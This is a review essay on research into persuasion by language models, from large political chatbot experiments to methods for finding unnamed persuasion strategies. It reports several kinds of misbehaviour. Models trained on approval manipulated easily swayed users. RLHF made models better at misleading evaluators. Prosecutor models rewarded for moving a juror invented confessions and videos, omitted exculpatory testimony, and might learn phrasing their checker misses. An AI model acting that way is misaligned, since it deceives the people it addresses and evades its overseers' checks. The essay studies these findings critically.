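*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a stance on one issue from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

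In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions. Six named an approach: giving facts and evidence, drawing out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), telling stories, pointing to what other people think, appealing to the person's own moral values, or using techniques from parliamentary debate. Another described all six and let the model choose, and the last only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Compared with a control group, the instruction to give facts moved people by 10.6 points, and the instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the latter. So models that were free to use any approach did not settle on the best of the listed ones, although nothing in these conversations rewarded them for doing so.

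The researchers then tried two kinds of training. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which did not make them significantly more or less persuasive. In the other, a version of GPT-4o learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and this "reward model" picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The selection was outcome-only because the reward model predicted only opinion change.

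Choosing among draft replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models, which had averaged 7.3 points without it. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

To explain these gains, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Anything that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it produce more claims. For example, selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models.

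The 1.15 extra claims look too few to explain the whole gain. At 0.3 points per claim, they would add about 0.35 points, but selection added 2.3. The rate comes from comparing instructions, and each claim may have added more in these conversations. Still, the reward model may well have been selecting for something besides the number of claims, and a count of claims can't show what it was.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to give facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. A large Llama model was no more persuasive when told to make information up than under the ordinary instruction to give facts. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

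Picking from 12 drafts is also a limited way to look for a new strategy. A reply that a model would write once in a thousand attempts has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being among the drafts at any given turn. The reward model also compared only drafts written under the same instruction, and the researchers note that choosing across instructions would probably have worked better.

### AI against expert persuaders

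*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. They included online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

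Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the online workers moved people 4.7 points more, the fundraisers 6.9, the tournament's best 7.2 and the debaters 8.3. AI beat every group, by margins of 4.6 to 8.2 points. The models had instructions to persuade with information, so they did not have to discover that approach.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. These debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see both how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Separately, the researchers made the AI write replies of human length at human speed.

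| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, which had the same knowledge and instructions as the unrestricted AI. AI's lead therefore depends on writing long replies quickly.

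Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims is the main reason. It predicted a group's average effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. But the table suggests it isn't the only reason, because the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims apparently had more effect. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Someone who receives 294 words in under a second has less time to think of objections than someone who waits a minute and a half for 55.

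Any coder would label these conversations "evidence-based persuasion", whether a debater made three claims or an AI made 37. This old label is correct, but it leaves out the number of claims, which is new and decided who won.

The label also doesn't explain why the claims worked. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. These explanations involve different susceptibilities, and the researchers say that their data can't distinguish them. People were not screening out the errors, since their sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

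When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People also gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking with fundraisers from a firm that used to collect for the charity. They then rated their conversation partner on seven mechanisms that might lead someone to donate, such as stirring emotions or helping them plan how to give. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although it had instructions to use only one, explaining what a donation achieves. People who feel convinced may rate everything about the persuader highly, so ratings like these are a poor guide to which strategy persuaded them.

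Evidence isn't the best approach for every purpose, either. In the experiments on real political actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. A label that predicts changes of opinion fairly well may therefore be poor at predicting whether someone will sign a petition.

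### Without a list of tactics

Giving a model a list of tactics may not make it much more persuasive. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with 233 people, a chatbot given only a hidden goal did about as well as one also given a set of psychological tactics. We can't tell from the success rates whether the first chatbot had already learned the tactics from human writing or did something else that worked equally well.

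*Spontaneous Persuasion* went further by giving five language models no instruction to persuade. The models answered simulated users who were seeking information or advice on topics taken from Reddit. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked all the replies, including its own, for the 40 strategies listed by Zeng and colleagues, a list that Wei and colleagues later extended. It found at least one strategy in 7,654 of 7,657 replies.

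The list covers almost every reply, which is a reason to worry about it. The most common label was "logical appeal", which applied to 69 per cent of replies. Its definition mentions logic, reasoning and "logical format", so it is hard to see how a helpful explanation could avoid the label. In one of the researchers' examples, a reply tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. They count this as social proof, but it could be meant to comfort someone who feels alone. If nearly every piece of advice counts as persuasion under this list, the list can't be used to tell when a model has started trying to persuade.

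The same procedure found a strategy in 63 per cent of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. People relied less on logic than the models did, and more on negative emotions and personal experience. Length may explain part of the gap in frequency, since a longer reply has more room for a strategy. The audit didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

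In nearly all these experiments, people had agreed to have a conversation about a topic that someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They had 3,160 people use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

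After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a ballot question, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom raised basic income. The subject came up in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added site features that encouraged talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the arguments. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too brief to have much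 effect. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

People who received the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The experiment limits what can be concluded from the larger numbers, because they describe conversations that rarely happen on their own. It is weaker evidence about what an optimising system could do, because its chatbot followed a cautious instruction written by people and was not rewarded for results. A system trained for eight weeks to change opinions might learn to raise the subject more skilfully, or to use something other than arguments. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a chatbot more persuasive than theirs.

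### Training on approval

Ordinary training has long given language models a related incentive, because the reward often measures whether people like an answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' approval. The models learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to manipulate and behaved normally with the others. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues found that training on evaluators' approval made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

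Neither reward was explicitly for persuasion. The models changed people's beliefs because doing so raised the models' ratings, much as a recommender system might change its users' tastes to get more clicks. Later work focused on the deception. According to Wei and colleagues, some researchers found that dishonesty learned in one setting can spread to unrelated ones, and others tried to train it away by rewarding honesty or having models monitor themselves.

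### A prosecutor rewarded for moving a juror

Wei and colleagues (October 2026) made a change of belief the explicit goal. Their material was 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each reduced to a short description and a numbered set of evidence. The model playing the prosecutor could see the evidence, and the model playing the juror could see only what the prosecutor revealed in three messages. Based on the juror's stated probability of guilt, the reward was

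final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encouraged the prosecutor to lay out its answer correctly. If a juror started at 0.1 and ended at 0.8, the prosecutor earned 0.7 plus whatever it got for layout.

"Neutral" jurors started at 0.5, while "stubborn" jurors started at 0.1 and had instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained for 100 steps.

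Training raised the average shift in stubborn jurors from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so after training both prosecutors could convince a sceptical juror of almost anyone's guilt. They did this largely by inventing evidence. They invented about one piece per trial before training and more than six afterwards, although they were instructed to be honest. After training, they also made more things up when acting as a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in.

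In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first message, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. The trained prosecutor then cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from the pub. The prosecutor must have invented the video, because the latest trials in the collection took place in 1913.

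A human juror would presumably have questioned the video, but this juror was a language model instructed that the evidence a prosecutor reveals "is always true". That instruction made it more susceptible to false evidence than real jurors are, and training produced a strategy that exploited this. The result is good evidence that rewarding only outcomes will lead a model to lie if lying increases its reward. It is much weaker evidence of how well such lies would work on people, or even on a language model that hadn't been told to believe them.

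Lying to a juror is a familiar strategy, and the label "false information" covers it. In principle, the label also passes the explanation test better than most, because a researcher could delete the invented evidence, keep everything else and measure how far the juror's belief falls. Wei and colleagues did not do this, but they did ask the prosecutors whether their own inventions were true. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising invented evidence, especially when asked mid-trial. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been error rather than deceit, which matters for any taxonomy that defines lying by what the sender knows.

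### "Over 90%"

In the same message as the surveillance video, the prosecutor announced that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Wei and colleagues classify this as belief coercion, one of three strategies they use to replace "exploiting weakness". It was among the strategies that increased most during training.

People often do this to one another. A barrister tells the jury that they can be sure, and a salesman talks as if the customer has already decided. On this reading, the tactic is an ordinary one expressed in numbers. The numbers may also have come from the prosecutor's instructions, which discussed prior beliefs and probabilities at length.

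But the juror was a language model that had to print a single decimal between 0 and 1. It was told not to reason out loud, and it gave its number before its explanation. A language model chooses each word or number partly based on the text before it, so "over 90%" in that text may make 0.9 a more likely answer for reasons unrelated to pressure. The tactic would then exploit how the juror produces numbers, and it might not affect a juror that only had to say "guilty" or "not guilty".

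People have a version of this weakness too, which negotiators exploit through anchoring. Anchoring is also on the 42-strategy list, classed as acceptable, and it too was associated with larger shifts in belief. So the same sentence could be labelled acceptable anchoring or misaligned coercion, and we couldn't tell from either label whether a person would respond to it as the juror did.

Researchers could test these explanations separately by changing the prosecutor's message. One version would replace "over 90%" with "very high", removing the number but keeping the pressure. Another would drop the pressure and mention the number only in an irrelevant fact, such as that 90% of the rooms in the street were let. If the irrelevant number raised the juror's estimate and forceful wording alone did not, "coercion" would be the wrong name for the cause. Testing the same messages on people who had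 to give a percentage would show whether the weakness is specific to language models.

The evidence so far is only correlational. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the case, the prosecutor and the prosecutor's instructions. They found that belief coercion, misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt. But they recorded only whether a strategy appeared in a trial, not when, so the juror could have been convinced before the prosecutor used it. In a forgery case, for example, the juror already put the probability of guilt at 0.92 when the prosecutor tried to coerce belief by declaring that it was "98% or higher".

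### Forty-two questions

Wei and colleagues had a language model check which of the 42 strategies on their list the prosecutor used in each trial. For most strategies, the model read the prosecutor's messages together with a definition of the strategy and answered yes or no. For false information, it listed the claims that matched nothing in the evidence and counted those that invented a specific fact, such as a witness or a document.

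They then had doctoral students review the model's verdicts on 30 transcripts. The students agreed with 95 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.81, which is high for this kind of work. However, the check covered only the 11 misaligned strategies, not the other 31. The students also reviewed the model's answers rather than coding the transcripts from scratch, which makes agreement more likely. The 30 transcripts came from prosecutors that had no reinforcement learning or were trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies. None came from a prosecutor trained on outcome-only reward, whose transcripts are the most likely to contain something unusual.

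The same model played the juror and did the checking. If the prosecutor found a phrase that the model failed to catch as a juror, the model might also fail to catch it as a checker.

Nobody looked for strategies outside the list. Each question was about a named strategy, so an unnamed tactic could show up only if it resembled a named one. Claims that went beyond the evidence without inventing a specific fact were labelled "other unsupported", along with anything doubtful, and did not count as false. This sensibly keeps the count of fabrications conservative, but it also puts the most ambiguous material in a leftover category, where an unfamiliar tactic could easily have gone unnoticed.

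The finding that outcome-only reward increases familiar misconduct is therefore solid, but it doesn't show that the prosecutors learned nothing else. Training left some room for stranger strategies, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of only 0.01. That is low enough for even a very rare message to displace an ordinary one if it is somewhat more persuasive. But 100 steps is little time to find such a message, and in the transcripts Wei and colleagues print, the trained prosecutors write ordinary, if overheated, courtroom English.

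### Penalising what is on the list

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutors honest. Describing the allowed and forbidden strategies helped at first, but the effect wore off during training. In one assault case, a prosecutor with these instructions listed the strategies it would avoid, including false claims, and then presented a threatening letter that did not exist. It had labelled the letter "evidence-based persuasion" in its plan, and a reader without access to the evidence would probably have given it the same label.

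Examples of clean arguments also helped for a while. Prosecutors trained to recognise fabricated evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but they went on using misaligned strategies about as often as before, because sending fabricated evidence still brought them more reward.

Changing the reward worked better. The prosecutor lost 0.3, a third of the most it could gain by moving a stubborn juror, for each of the 11 misaligned strategies that the checker found in a trial. The table shows the changes over 200 training steps, with and without clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

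| Prosecutor | Clean examples first? | Misaligned strategies per trial | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalised prosecutors became more persuasive, but by much less than those trained on outcome alone, whose shifts had grown by about 76 and 132 per cent. Coercion fell more than distortion did. Similar trade-offs appeared when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror.

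A penalty of this kind discourages only the strategies on the list. The same model supplied the penalties and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could have improved its score by learning phrasing that the model failed to flag. The human review gives some reassurance, because it included penalised prosecutors halfway through training and the students mostly agreed with the model about them. But the review covered only a handful of transcripts, and the students answered the same 11 questions as the model.

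The theft trial shows that a model can still leave out important evidence after penalised training. The smaller prosecutor no longer invented a confession or a video. It described the real evidence and argued from it, and the juror's probability of guilt rose from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82, enough to convict. But in those two messages the prosecutor never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself, which makes the story much less clear.

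None of the 42 strategies covers leaving evidence out. "Framing" comes closest, but it concerns how someone presents information, and "misrepresentation" requires distorting an item that the prosecutor has mentioned. The penalty didn't cause the omission, since the unpenalised prosecutor had left out the same testimony. The game also allows it, and the juror's instructions warn that a prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence. Still, choosing what to reveal is the prosecutor's main decision in the game, and the list has no name for the most obvious way to abuse it. The tactic isn't new, since lawyers have long known about it and the theory of deception that Yeo and colleagues used includes concealment.

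### Choosing from a fixed list

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), Ju and colleagues trained a model to choose from a list of 11 psychological strategies according to which had worked. This is a reasonable way to find out which strategy suits which situation, and the results are easy to label because every message starts with a label. But like the program that chose among listed strategies when asking for donations, this method can't reveal a new strategy.

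The prosecutors in the Old Bailey trials, by contrast, could write whatever they liked. If they discovered a strategy that nobody has named, it is in their transcripts, but someone would have to read those transcripts without relying on the 42 questions to find it.

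## Discovering strategies without a prior list

Researchers can search transcripts for recurring patterns without first writing a list of strategies, an approach called unsupervised discovery. Some methods group similar texts, some look for features that predict an outcome, and some have a language model describe how two sets of texts differ. Researchers have used all three on persuasion or closely related subjects. Another method looks for patterns inside a trained system, and its clearest example comes from chess.

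### Grouping similar texts

A clustering program needs only the texts. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-4's messages. It then groups texts with similar numbers, and a person or a language model reads a sample from each group and names it. Topic models, an older alternative, use word counts to find sets of words that tend to appear together, such as "combat", "medal" and "rank". Each set is a topic, and the model represents each text as a mixture of topics.

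Both methods detect topics more easily than tactics. If one message about a new tram line flatters the reader and another quotes accident figures, a clustering program will probably still group them together, because most of the words in both are about trams.

A result in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation. The researchers used BERTopic, a program that clusters embeddings, to produce 20 candidate features for each of three sets of texts, then tested the features on held-out texts. Twelve of the 20 features for restaurant reviews predicted the star rating, and ten of the 20 for congressional speeches predicted the speaker's party. Only one of the 20 for headlines predicted which of two headlines for the same article would get more clicks. Reviews and speeches vary a lot in subject, but two headlines for the same article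 differ mostly in how they try to attract readers, which resembles a persuasion strategy.

Splitting text into shorter pieces can help reveal strategies. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) analyses 2,904 conversations from an experiment on empathy. The researchers split people's messages into 29,520 sentence-length pieces and used a neural network to find 128 recurring themes. A sentence such as "I'm sorry to hear that" has little subject matter, so its role in the conversation is easier to see. The same approach could work on sales calls or political conversations, but it would miss a tactic that takes several turns, such as feigning interest in a worthless item and conceding it later.

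Topic models also make it very hard to isolate the effect of any single topic on readers, as Fong and Grimmer (2016) point out in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*. A text's topic shares must add up to 100 per cent, so if a politician's biography is 20 points more about military service, it must be 20 points less about other topics.

### Features that predict an outcome

Fong and Grimmer avoid the problem by letting each text have any combination of features. Their method needs a collection of texts, randomly assigned to people, and a measure of how each person responded.

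The researchers took 1,246 biographies of congressional candidates from Wikipedia, removed the names, and had 1,886 people rate up to four candidates each, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then divided the 5,303 ratings in half. On one half, they used a statistical model to find sets of words that recurred across biographies and helped to explain the ratings. This produced ten features, each a list of characteristic words. On the other half, they used the model to identify each biography's features without looking at the ratings, then estimated each feature's effect on the ratings.

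No one specified military service or legal training in advance, but the model found two features about military service that raised ratings by 3.2 and 4.0 points, and one about legal training that lowered them by 2.3. A feature about advanced degrees raised ratings by 2.4 points, so voters don't seem to dislike education in general.

Because people received biographies at random, differences between readers can't explain these effects, but content that the ten features don't cover could. If lawyers' biographies also tend to mention wealthy families, and none of the features covers wealth, the estimated effect of a law degree could include the effect of family wealth. Fong and Grimmer therefore have to assume that a person would respond in the same way to any two biographies with the same features.

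Word counts also miss a good deal of meaning. "Oil companies" appears both in speeches that defend the oil industry and in speeches that attack it. Movva and colleagues therefore start from embeddings. A single number in an embedding usually mixes many meanings, so they use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each embedding with a few features from a large set. For one text, the calculation is:

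z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and z lists the strength of each feature. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative strengths to zero. The network then uses the few remaining features to approximate the embedding as ê, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. If an embedding had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.2, and the network rebuilt them as 0.5 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05.

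Training minimizes the loss across all the texts. Because the network can use only a few features for each text, the loss is lowest when each feature represents something many texts share. Similarly, if every dish in a cookbook had to be described with at most eight ingredients from a list of a thousand, the list should contain ingredients that many dishes use, such as garlic. Training uses no predefined features and no labels for which texts succeeded.

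Movva and colleagues then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features and keeps only 20 of them. For each one, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and describes the difference.

They tried this on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Of the 20 descriptions, 15 still predicted clicks in about 4,400 new pairs of headlines, compared with one from BERTopic. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while those that put a question to the reader or were about people helping their community got fewer. Influencing clicks counts as persuasion in the wider sense, although a click is a small action.

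Earlier researchers had proposed five features for the same headlines. All 15 of the new features remained significant after Movva and colleagues controlled for those five, and adding them raised a measure of predictive accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, from 0.59 to 0.70. Researchers could check a persuasion taxonomy in the same way. For example, they could label each message with the 42 strategies that Wei and colleagues used, then test whether the discovered features still predicted changes of belief after controlling for those labels. If they did, the labels would miss something, although it might only be the topic or length of the message. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can control for such variables while selecting the features.

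*FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features, so it makes sense to repeat the training and trust the features that recur. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that sparse autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Looking for unlisted strategies is a discovery task of this kind.

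### Asking a language model how texts differ

A more direct approach is to give a language model two sets of texts, such as successful and failed conversations, and have it describe the differences. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) found that their best system's description was similar to a human one on 76 per cent of 54 tasks.

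In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tell the model what they want to learn. The model reads a few texts from each set and proposes descriptions that fit one set better than the other. The researchers repeat this with different samples until they have 60 descriptions. Another model then checks each description against individual texts, and the researchers keep it only if the difference between the sets is significant at the 0.1 per cent level. People then check some of the remaining descriptions on texts that the system has never seen.

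Zhong and colleagues ran this system on a collection of 675 problems and got 3,296 descriptions. They paid people to check 21 of them, and these people confirmed 13. One was that passengers on Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary complained about legroom more often than passengers on Air Canada itself. The success rate for all 3,296 is probably lower than 13 in 21, because the researchers picked descriptions that seemed likely to be confirmed. The collection includes successful and failed Craigslist negotiations, but the five discoveries the researchers describe in detail are about other subjects.

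More recently, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applied this approach to persuasion. GPT-5 mini read small batches of conversations between people and political chatbots and suggested why some chatbots were more persuasive than others. The researchers merged the suggestions into ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on each one. They chose this method so that the strategies could differ from any existing taxonomy.

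A model that reads ten conversations at a time can easily miss a rare tactic, but one that reads thousands at once may overlook details. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a model compare only two texts at a time and list the features on which they differ. They then combine the comparisons statistically. If Δ is the true difference between two texts on some feature, the model picks the text that it read first as having more of the feature with probability

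1 / (1 + e^−(Δ + β))

where β is the model's bias towards whichever text comes first. If the texts are equal and β is 0.2, the model picks the first text 55 per cent of the time. Estimating β from many comparisons lets the researchers remove the bias. They also learn from silence, since a model is less likely to mention a feature on which two texts hardly differ.

To test their method, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 job application letters with 16 planted relevant features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4, given the whole set of letters, recovered 13.

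The researchers then applied the method to 300 exchanges from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes their mind. The method found 29 features of replies, including concrete illustrations, structured rebuttals and a confrontational tone. The researchers used these features to predict which of two replies to the same post had won the award.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct on 800 new pairs |
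|---|---|
| 3,205 features that earlier researchers designed | 63.75% |
| The 29 discovered features | 62.63% |
| 16 features that a model suggested without reading any exchanges | 61.25% |
| The length of the reply | 59.25% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the discovered features may be no better than those a model suggested without access to the data. On this forum, the search seems to have found little about persuasion that a language model could not have suggested on its own. This is not very surprising, because people wrote the replies. Transcripts from a system rewarded only for outcomes would be a better place to look for new strategies.

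### Concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters. Their method requires the program's internal activations as well as the moves it considered and rejected.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on one. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept, such as gaining space, lies behind the choice. They look for a list of numbers, v, such that

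v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers in the continuation that it chose, and z⁻ for those in one that it rejected. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, so v acts as a score that stays at least as high along the chosen line as along the rejected one. Many lists could satisfy this condition, and the researchers take the one whose entries have the smallest total size. Most of its entries are then zero, which keeps the concept simple.

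The search for concepts in AlphaZero covered only positions in which two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours concepts that the program learned late. The results also needed filtering, because many concepts were familiar or applied to only one position.

One filter tests whether another player can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether this improved its play in others more than training on random positions did. The requirement that the earlier version rarely find the right moves before training removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

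Another filter tested whether each concept was new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of internal activity from each set. They rejected a concept if the patterns from human games could reconstruct it just as well as those from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

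Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster faced only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth one's improvement was one puzzle. Together, they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. That is encouraging, but some of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from easier puzzles in the second set. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out these explanations.

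The concepts were partly familiar. In one, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the enemy king so that it can later give up its queen for a lasting advantage. Chess players know both ideas, but they rarely sacrifice a queen for such slow compensation. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant. If persuasive systems are similar, their strategies may be tactics that human taxonomies already list, used at moments when no person would use them.

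This method is still only a possibility for persuasion. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) comes fairly close, using simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to follow persuasion through a conversation. But these classifiers learn from examples of things researchers have already named. To look for unnamed strategies, researchers would need a sender that compares several options before it acts. Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agent did this, as did the political chatbots that picked each reply from several drafts. Researchers could compare the chosen messages with the rejected ones, and use transcripts of human persuaders for the novelty filter.

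### Testing what a search finds

A search through thousands of texts will always find something. To separate real strategies from accidents, researchers can take these steps:

1. Split the data in half at random, keeping all the messages from one conversation together.
2. Search for features in one half only.
3. Write down the features that seem to work, then test them on the other half.
4. Write new messages with and without each surviving feature, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
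5. Assign the new messages at random to new receivers and measure the effect.

Suppose a search produces 500 candidate features, and researchers test whether each one predicts how far people's opinions moved. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a feature with no real connection to opinion change has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If none of the 500 has a real connection, about 25 will still pass, and researchers could mistake them for new strategies.

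A stricter threshold solves this problem but creates another. Dividing 5 per cent by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, gives a threshold of 0.01 per cent. The expected number of false positives falls from 25 to 0.05. However, the test will now miss many real features. Suppose 20 of the 500 are real and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing at the 5 per cent level in either half of the data. With normally distributed test statistics, the expected numbers are:

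| Test | False positives if none is real | Real features found, if 20 are real | False positives, if 20 are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half at 5% | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| First half at 0.01% | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Both halves at 5% | 1.25 | 13 | 1.2 |
| First half at 5%, second half with a Bonferroni correction for the features that remain | 0.05 or less | 5 | 0.03 |

Requiring a feature to pass in both halves keeps most of the real ones and removes nearly all of the false ones. The figure of 25 assumes that nobody looked at the outcomes while producing the candidates. If a language model suggests candidates after comparing successful and failed conversations, they will tend to fit those particular conversations, and far more than 5 per cent may look significant when researchers test them on the same data. Even a strict threshold is then unreliable, but the held-out half still gives a fair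 test.

Even a short list of strategies can produce false positives. Petrova and colleagues point out that the original study of the Save the Children dialogues tested ten strategies on 252 dialogues and found one, giving information about how to donate, that was significant at the 5 per cent level without correction for multiple tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will reach that level.

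Zhong and colleagues used a less strict correction on their 21 descriptions. It allows some false discoveries but keeps their expected share below 10 per cent, so about one of the 13 descriptions that passed may be false. This trade-off is often sensible when another experiment will follow. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends generating many features and testing them together.

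A feature that passes on the held-out half has predictive validity, but only the new messages can show whether it has a causal effect. These messages are hard to write because adding a personal story also makes a message longer and perhaps more vivid. Researchers can have several people write each pair of messages, match the two versions for length, and check that the discovered feature is stronger in one of them.

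They also need many receivers. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions requires about 1,570 people per version. Testing the 14 or so features that pass in both halves would take about 44,000 people if each feature had its own experiment. That is fewer than the 77,000 who took part in the largest study of political chatbots, and varying several features in the same messages would reduce the number. Testing on simulated receivers would be much cheaper, but the results might not apply to people.

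### Do the names bring human categories back?

These methods start without a list, but most produce one when a person or a language model names the patterns found. Those names come from human experience. If a system had discovered a strategy unlike anything people do, the namer might call it "building rapport" because that was the nearest phrase, or discard it as incoherent. The search would then appear to confirm that the system used only familiar tactics.

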